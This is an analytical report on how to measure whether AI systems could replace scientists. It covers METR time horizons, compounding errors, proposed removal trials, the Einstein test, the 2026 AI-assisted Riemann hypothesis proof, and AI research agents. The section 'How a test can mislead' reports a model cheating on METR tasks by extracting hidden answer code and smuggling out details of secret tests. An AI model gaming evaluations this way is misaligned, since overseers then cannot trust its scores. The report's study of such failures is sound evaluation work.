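METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of other differences from real work: no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. A biologist with one tissue sample and a rival laboratory faces the opposite conditions. The benchmark is still some evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because a model that fails at tidy two-hour tasks would hardly succeed at messy ones. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that it provides almost none. The horizon is better understood as close to an upper limit on the length of real tasks a model can do. According to METR (2026), one reason to expect it to be too high is that companies can train their models on any kind of task that a computer can grade.

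OpenAI's internal data support this reading. In a November update on its own research, the company estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks worth four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The horizon for this work at 50 per cent success is therefore probably around two or three hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's suite. At 80 per cent success, Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that projections from benchmark scores are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

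These ratios shouldn't be taken literally. METR times people who are new to a task, and somebody who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, so hours on the two scales aren't equivalent. In OpenAI's data, the 50 per cent horizon is roughly ten times the 80 per cent horizon on Naam's figure, whereas for Mythos Preview on METR's suite it is about four times. The length of a task therefore seems to matter less in real research, presumably because the kind of task matters more. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

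METR has begun to test judgement directly. The task suite used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes much longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful, but they saw improvement from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Designing evaluations is closer to a scientist's job than any coding task is, but the scores depend on the opinions of a few experts at one organisation.

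A test can also compare costs, which most of the thresholds for replacing scientists ignore. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person is better value above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or about 2,500 dollars at 150 dollars an hour, and most of that time went on ideas that failed. Six AI models could spend up to 10,000 dollars per run, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and 3,300 dollars. The figure for human contributors is a rough estimate from two interviews and an AI model's guesses, but the result fits other evidence that agents are good value for small improvements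 and fall behind on larger ones.

### How errors accumulate

Most research projects are too long for any of these suites, and a system that is reliable at each step can still be unreliable over a whole project. Suppose a study has twenty steps, each of which depends on the one before. If the system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes the study correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, that probability more than doubles, to about 82 per cent.

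People also make mistakes at each step, and science works because they catch many of them. The table shows what happens to the 95 per cent system if something checks each step and the system retries once whenever the check finds an error.

| Errors the check catches | Reliability of each step | Chance that all twenty steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Four in five | 98.8% | 79% |
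| All | 99.75% | 95% |

In the row for four in five, 1 per cent of steps contain an error that the check misses, and another 0.2 per cent fail again on the retry. The calculation assumes that the check never rejects correct work and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The second assumption may well be false for machines, because a model that misunderstood the problem once will often misunderstand it again. If half the retries repeat the original error, even a perfect check raises the chance of a sound study only to about 60 per cent.

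The benefit of retrying therefore depends on how good the checks are, which varies greatly between fields. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a programmer can test code by running it. But in a yeast experiment, a contaminated plate may give a plausible growth curve, and the error may go unnoticed until another laboratory gets a different result.

It is also unclear how to extrapolate from tasks that take hours to projects that take weeks. Suppose a system with a 16-hour horizon attempts a project that would take a person 160 hours. If uncorrected errors occur at a constant rate, its chance of success halves every 16 hours, falling to about 0.1 per cent. On METR's logistic curve, with b equal to 1, the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 9 per cent. Because the two curves agree at 16 hours but differ widely at 160, only tests on long projects could show which is more accurate.

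### Review, confirmation and removal

A long project that produces something new has no answer key, but one way to judge it is blind review. An organiser would collect papers by machines and by people on similar subjects, remove the names, and ask experts which they would publish. This tests whether a machine can choose a question and make a convincing case. AI systems have already written papers that passed peer review. However, reviewers seldom repeat the work, and they disagree with each other. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent about a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, the committees reached different decisions on 23 per cent of them. Because of this inconsistency, a machine that submitted enough mediocre papers would get some accepted by luck.

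Independent confirmation is a better standard because it tests the finding rather than the writing. Another group, with no stake in the result, repeats the experiment or tries to use the discovery. This can take years, and often nobody tries, as happened with the yeast robot Adam. A machine's record should be compared with that of human scientists, whose findings also fail such tests. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies and found statistically significant effects in only 36 per cent of the repeats, although nearly all the originals had reported them. Confirmation also doesn't show how much help the machine had.

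Testing whether a machine can replace scientists would require removing the scientists from some research groups. A funder could randomly assign ten of thirty similar groups to work without AI, ten to use it freely, and ten to have the machine do the research while people do only an agreed minimum, such as signing safety forms. After a fixed period, outside experts who don't know which group produced each result would count the results that others have confirmed. The trial would have to last long enough for the groups without scientists to use up the ideas those scientists left behind. Otherwise, a machine might look like a good replacement when it was only finishing projects the scientists had started.

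No company has reported a trial like this, and the existing evidence is much weaker. OpenAI asked its researchers about the reverse case, what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. These are large numbers, but the choice was hypothetical. People can also be wrong about whether tools speed them up or slow them down. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to assign work at random instead of relying on people's impressions.

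METR assessed Anthropic's research from inside the company, without removing anyone. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether an organisation that relies on a company's cooperation can act as a check on it. A removal trial would have the same problem, since only the company could run it.

### The Einstein test

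In Hassabis's proposed test, as the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes it, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he says, "that would be AGI". The test is attractive because physicists already know the theory is correct and important, and a system with no access to later knowledge couldn't pass by remembering the answer.

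Keeping later knowledge out of the test is difficult. A scan of an 1890 textbook may come with a modern preface, and libraries misdate some of their files. A few sentences about curved spacetime could spoil the test. The people running it can also supply later knowledge themselves. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and an unexplained drift of about 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. If the examiner asks the system to combine these four things, she has done a good part of Einstein's work for it. Nor has the system made the discovery if it produces ten thousand theories and she picks out the right one because she recognises it.

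Data are another problem. In 2025, Daniel Göttlich and colleagues, a group of historians and economists, announced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on old texts, with separate cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. They used 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Qwen3, the modern model family whose design they borrowed, was trained on about 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. Ranke-4B was meant to let historians question a model that has no information about later events, not to carry out Hassabis's test. Even its earliest version would be unsuitable for that test, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity in 1913. If a model this small failed to find the theory, one could not tell whether it lacked creativity or training data. Training a second model on the same amount of modern text and testing it on ordinary physics would help to separate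 the two explanations.

This test, like the Nobel Turing Challenge, sets too high a standard for judging whether a machine could replace scientists, since almost no physicist alive in 1911 would have passed it. Passing would be astonishing, but the test covers only one theoretical problem, chosen because it turned out to have a beautiful answer, and involves no experiments. A more useful version would include dozens of discoveries of varying difficulty, many of them the sort a competent researcher makes, along with ideas from the same period that seemed promising but led nowhere. The examiner could then see whether the system can distinguish good problems from bad ones.

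### How a test can mislead

The simplest way for a test to go wrong is for the system to have seen the answers, or something very like them, in training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025 the leading models had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company that trained its model on similar problems for commercial reasons would have raised its horizon without intending to cheat. Secret tasks help, and so do questions about results that appeared after the model's training ended. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI scores is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them. The same acceleration may not have happened in fields such as geology.

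A system may also cheat on a test instead of solving the problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such runs, and METR considered neither figure reliable. A machine doing laboratory research could cheat in an equivalent way by adjusting the analysis until the result is significant. Evaluators can't detect this from the score alone, so they have to read the records of what the system did.

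Publishing only the best of many attempts can make a weak system look strong. A system that solves a problem once in twenty tries has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in fifty. Publishing only the success is fine if a reliable check can identify it, as with a formal proof, and the developer reports and counts the cost of all fifty attempts. Without such a check, the attempt that looks best may only have been lucky. When METR verified the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its speed contest, it found that they were random noise.

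Because experts are slow and expensive, testers increasingly use AI models as judges, as OpenAI did to estimate its agents' success rates. A judge that can't tell a strong argument from a fluent one will reward fluency, and a system trained against that judge will learn to produce more of it. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments, a task somewhat like reviewing a paper. Testers who use an AI judge should therefore have experts mark a random sample and publish how often the experts disagree with the judge. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when graders assess the whole work instead of relying on automatic checks.

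Unrecorded human help is the hardest flaw to detect afterwards without a log like the one King asks for. Such help need not be dishonest, since scientists routinely suggest a different variable to a colleague or advise her to drop an unpromising project.

### The minimum record

Anyone who claims that a machine has replaced a scientist should publish at least the following:

- the job in question, which scientist the machine is supposed to match, and which duties, such as teaching or choosing the question, the claim leaves out;
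- every project the machine attempted, including failures and abandoned runs, and how the testers chose them;
- a log of all human contributions;
- the exact model, tools and data, and what the testers did to rule out answers seen in training;
- the full cost in money and time, including experiments, supervision and repairs;
- the results of human scientists who had the same problems and resources;
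- who judged the work, whether they knew its origin, and how they looked for cheating;
- which findings an independent group has tried to confirm, and what happened.

The record should also state who paid for the test and who could change the report. METR already does some of this. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) notes that it received no payment and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such disclosures let outsiders see which conclusions rest on evidence they can't check.

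## What do the AI-assisted proofs of 2026 show about replacing mathematicians?

Mathematics is the science where a machine's work is easiest to test, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however the machine found it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. He found the proof with Claude. It is almost certainly correct, but it is harder to say how much of a mathematician's job Claude did.

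### The hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859 while studying how primes become rarer among larger numbers. He used the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the endless sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann guessed that all these other zeros have real part 1/2, and so lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if he was right, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

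For example, a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers. It is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026). The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of how many numbers are checked, which is a million in this case. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, which help to count primes of a given kind, such as those ending in 7.

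### Who did what

Alpöge described the collaboration in a four-page note, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge chose the problem, which he had been planning for since his student days. He also chose the approach, which was to imitate a proof from a simpler branch of mathematics.

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov gave an elementary proof of a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, where the task is to count points instead of primes. Roughly, he constructed a function that equals zero many times over at each point he wanted to count. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. Mathematicians show that a zero is repeated by differentiating the function, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

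Alpöge was combining two ideas that had worked in a toy version of the problem, and he wrote that he "guided us to the right situation" in the real one. He and Claude then considered theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of lifts would take the place of Stepanov's multiple zeros. To bound a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and counted tens of similar contributions from Claude.

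It is unclear who first thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge, but he wrote only that the toy version "led us" to it. He also doesn't separate his work from Claude's on the Lean code, which he says "Claude and I" wrote. Claude must have written nearly all of its 17 million lines, because his timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, which works out to about 400,000 lines a day. Zvi takes the timeline's first entry, "Stepanov determinant", to be a result that OpenAI announced that day. If so, part of the starting point may have come from another company's AI.

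All of this comes from one participant. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He also did not say which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A log of the kind King recommends would show how often Alpöge redirected the work and how many of his suggestions failed.

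### What the computers checked

Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from a few logical axioms. A kernel can have bugs, but programmers have written several in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

A computer-checked proof can be valid without proving the intended theorem. Suppose someone formalizing the Riemann hypothesis mistakenly defined the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function so that no number qualified. The statement that they all have real part 1/2 would then be true because there would be no exceptions, and the proof checker would accept a proof of it. People therefore have to read the definitions and the final statement, but they can leave the steps in between to the computer.

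People had already done this part for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Volunteers had compiled the code, used two separate tools to confirm that its final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and checked the proof with several kernels.

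Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas behind them. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that one widely shared refutation has not persuaded the experts.

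Other results that month had weaker support. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean proofs that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. This is an algebraic analogue of the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) quotes an admission in Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, that the match between the formal statements and the intended claims "was judged only by AI readers". The proof-checking kernels cannot detect a mistake in that match.

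A week later Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to other zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Axiom's code compiles but assumes three theorems from the literature as axioms, and that someone still has to check that the code states them correctly.

### A proof that few people can explain

The original code was far longer than it needed to be. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers found the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. Automatically deleting unused code would have removed about 8 per cent at most, and the trimmed version never compiled.

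On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a complete rewrite about 76,000 lines long and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The shorter version passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Many newspapers repeated Alpöge's remark that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said he had been joking, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

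A mathematician can read all 76,000 lines of Lean without learning why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them. AI wrote much of two other expositions, which run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and by 1 December no independent person had reviewed either in full.

Part of the proof's main idea is now clear. The proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. In the simplest example of this conflict, the only whole number divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 is zero. In the proof, these two constraints eventually lead to the exponent 1/2.

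The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge collects complaints from mathematicians who wanted an explanation first. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled". Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof without fully understanding it.

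A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagrees with Conrad. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) writes that a proof used to exist only if its author understood it, but proof and understanding are now "two quite different things". He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away, and adds, "Now the work on RH can begin." He seems right that it should be kept, since withholding a correct proof would only have delayed the explanation. But Radziwiłł's point still holds, because mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and mostly wanted a proof for what it would teach them. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, hopes that a proof people understand would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" connecting branches of mathematics.

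The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as open in late November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal published the proof in early 2027, nobody could receive the prize before 2029.

### How often do the machines succeed?

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of a long series of results. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, posted related results obtained with several language models. The main ideas behind their results came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa,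 who had already shown a breakdown with rougher forces. On 20 November, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

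A list of successes doesn't show how many problems the machine attempted. In *OpenAI, updated*, Persiflage (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour from August that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions, which he thought was in the expected range. That 2 per cent success rate wouldn't make the machine a poor mathematician, since a person who solved one in fifty hard open problems would be outstanding. A success rate is more useful when it comes from a fixed budget and a known set of open problems, as in Epoch AI's FrontierMath run on problems posed by Paul Erdős.

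Failed attempts waste less of a machine's time when it can recognise its own mistakes. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had increased the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 copies of itself to check its attempts. Some copies searched for counterexamples or proved the result again from scratch. A human mathematician might need her whole career to try and abandon that many ideas.

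Most mathematicians never solve a famous problem, so ordinary results matter more for their jobs. Persiflage thinks AI can now generate a huge number of results that a reasonable, though not necessarily good or great, journal would have published if people had written them. If he is right, AI can already do much of the work that gets an ordinary mathematician published.

### Does it still take a mathematician?

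On one reading, Claude did the hardest part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prized such problems because they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection discovered. In October he suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge, who knows best what happened, wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". James Maynard, a Fields medallist like Tao, told Nature that the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understand it.

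The other reading is that the proof needed an exceptional mathematician to direct the machine. Steven Strogatz of Cornell described the pair as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Alpöge recognised which toy problem mattered and where to find its counterpart. Persiflage thinks he may be better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

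The August result is the best evidence against a permanent need for such direction, because the Anthropic employee who supervised it mostly sent messages such as "keep going". But the task was easier, and Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right about the approaches, since the November proof took a different route, which Alpöge had set. According to VentureBeat, a 16-year-old student has also solved combinatorial conjectures with her own AI system, so less famous problems may not need an expert.

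A single proof doesn't show how much came from the mathematician and how much from the model. A better test would be to give the same model and budget to several number theorists and several graduate students, and also to run the model on that budget without guidance. If the unaided model did nearly as well as the one guided by number theorists, their guidance would add little. There is also a human attempt at the hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, but he says it is far from ready.

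Understanding differs from direction because people want some of it for themselves. A machine might one day write a perfect explanation of a proof, but somebody would still have to read it to understand the proof. Universities would probably not pay as many people to read proofs as they now pay to find them.

### When no proof checker can settle the claim

Physicists can't rely on Lean in the same way, because a theory can be mathematically consistent and still fail to describe nature. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity. He had worked on it with GPT-6 Astra for months, using about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

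Einstein's general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime. When physicists apply the usual quantum methods to it, some calculations give infinite answers. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) starts with a causal diamond, the region between the light spreading from one event and the light converging on a later one. He first solves the constraints that Einstein's theory imposes on the region's boundary, which leaves a smaller set of independent variables. Then he turns these into quantum quantities and joins neighbouring regions by summing over the possible states of their shared boundary.

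Chandrasekaran claims that all these sums are finite. As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. He gets a finite formula where the usual approximation gives an infinity. He also recovers the standard formula for black hole entropy and, at low energies, Einstein's equations.

Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity*, calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. One of his objections is that turning a classical theory into a quantum one involves arbitrary choices, such as the order in which to multiply quantum operators. Unlike with ordinary numbers, this order affects the result, so different orders can give different theories.

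*ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации* (2026) describes another criticism, that Chandrasekaran takes it as an axiom that physical laws do not depend on the choice of coordinates, without proving that a consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* adds that the theory omits matter and so far predicts nothing measurable, and that one important step is heuristic, according to a footnote. It also notes that Oppenheim has a rival theory.

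Other physicists disagree about whether the work has any value. Peter Woit of Columbia called it worthless and a publicity stunt for OpenAI, while Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that it contains calculations that would once have taken years, as Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports. Oppenheim had Claude review the paper, and it listed more than a dozen problems, which physicists would also have to judge.

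Agreement with known formulas is some evidence for the theory, but it is weaker than it looks. Chandrasekaran and Astra both knew which answers a successful theory should give, so a hidden assumption could have biased the derivation towards them. Volunteers confirmed 17 million lines of Lean in about a day, but nobody has a comparable procedure for checking this paper. AI has made such papers much faster to write, but apparently not much faster to judge. Chandrasekaran says it is the scientist's job to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and assess the answers.

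A formal check can settle part of a question in physics. In November OpenAI published the physicist Nathaniel Craig's account of work on the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles. Physicists have struggled for decades to define it fully on a lattice, a grid of points that replaces continuous space. Craig supplied a strategy, and Astra led the detailed proof work, some of it in Lean. A computer can check the theorem, but a physicist had to recognise that the result was "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

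### Which thresholds do these cases bear on?

| Work | What people contributed | What the AI contributed | How far others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More zeros on Riemann's line (August) | The task and encouragement | The search, the proofs and a draft paper | Mathematicians can read the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | The problem, the direction and some of the ideas | Decisive steps and nearly all the code | Kernels accept it; few people can explain it |
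| Standard Model on a lattice | The strategy | Most of the detailed proof | Lean covers part of it; physicists must judge its relevance |
| Quantum gravity | The question, the physical assumptions and the judgement | Help with calculations and proofs | Only by expert argument |

In the August result, people set the question and Claude decided how to pursue it, which resembles Level 3 on King's scale with a proof search in place of experiments. The work on the Riemann hypothesis was at Level 2 or 3, depending on how often Alpöge intervened, so the more important discovery was not clearly the more autonomous one. None of the four reached Level 4, at which the system chooses its own questions within a broad field.

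The Riemann proof comes closest to meeting the Nobel Turing Challenge's requirement of major discoveries, since Claude seems to have supplied at least one decisive idea. The challenge also requires the system to choose its topics and explain its discoveries, and Claude did little of either. To meet Hassabis's standard for AGI, Claude would have had to come up with a conjecture as deep as Riemann's.

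It is harder to decide whether these systems qualify as STEM-level AGI. The version limited to one hard science, if mathematics counts as one, requires a machine to be as productive as a good mathematician across the whole job. These systems now appear to match or exceed good mathematicians at finding proofs, but there is much less evidence that they can decide which questions are worth asking or write an account that mathematicians can learn from.

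The proofs are weakest as evidence of progress towards PASTA (a process for automating scientific and technological advancement). The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use, and most technology depends on sciences in which claims are tested by experiment rather than with proof-checking software.

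## How much research outside mathematics can AI systems carry out?

Outside mathematics, someone usually has to judge a finding or repeat the experiment behind it. AI systems have gone furthest in computer science, where a study needs no laboratory.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist carries out the whole machine-learning research cycle, from proposing an idea and writing the code to running the experiments, analysing the data and writing the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described the system in *Nature* in March, but its best-known result dates from 2025. Its developers, led by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, sent three of its unedited manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6. Sakana AI reports that the average of these scores was above the acceptance threshold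 and higher than the scores of 55 per cent of the papers written by people. The developers then withdrew the paper, as they had planned.

The standard was fairly low, since workshops take more preliminary work than the main conference does. This workshop also specialised in negative results, and the accepted paper reported one, so it hardly mattered that the idea had not worked. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* acknowledges that the other two manuscripts failed. People supplied the broad topic and picked which manuscripts to submit.

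*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less favourable comparison, in which several AI systems each built a program to classify variable stars from about 40,000 records of their changing brightness. A model using features that experts had designed by hand averaged 84 per cent across the seven types of star. Three AI systems did slightly better, but the second version of The AI Scientist scored only 63 per cent. Queen and colleagues' own system scored highest, at 86 per cent, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

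According to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), the AI Scientist works only in computer science so far, though its developers expect the approach to extend to other fields. Lu and colleagues warn that such systems could overload reviewers and add noise to the literature.

### Good engineering, poor judgement

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried what they call a shadow evaluation to avoid the luck involved in blind review. They gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one question per agent, and asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the result like any other conference submission. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

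One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, and rented processors for experiments. People intervened three times, to work around a software bug, to add the sixth day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

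The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

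The main problem was that the agents abandoned good ideas too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, each after a small test. It then concluded that no approach of this kind could work, which one grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

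Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their group are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But when they repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model of the time because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. Better models have come out since, so the result is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about those at the end of the year.

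### Automated researchers with a score to beat

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with two authors at Anthropic, used the same model and got much better results. Its agents had to train small language models out of ten known faults, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each fault had three to five tests, scored by the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. A rise from 40 to 55 per cent, for example, closed a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven improvement.

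Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard, wrote up a proposed method, trained the model for about half an hour, got a score and started again. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Five agents cost at most $960 for the full 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the processors, while one researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

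However, the comparison is very uneven. The researchers had one attempt and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and so probably too high. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own starting point.

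In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72 per cent.

### Why the two studies disagree

Since both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, the difference must come mainly from the tasks and how each team set up its agents. Chen's agents received a number after every attempt, so they could see at once whether a change had helped. Kirgis's agents received pages of criticism that mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and they got no indication of whether a different idea would do better. It was also harder for Chen's agents to stick with a failing method, because they could see on a leaderboard when another agent was ahead and they began every attempt in a fresh session. Kirgis's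 agents could have started over from scratch but rarely did.

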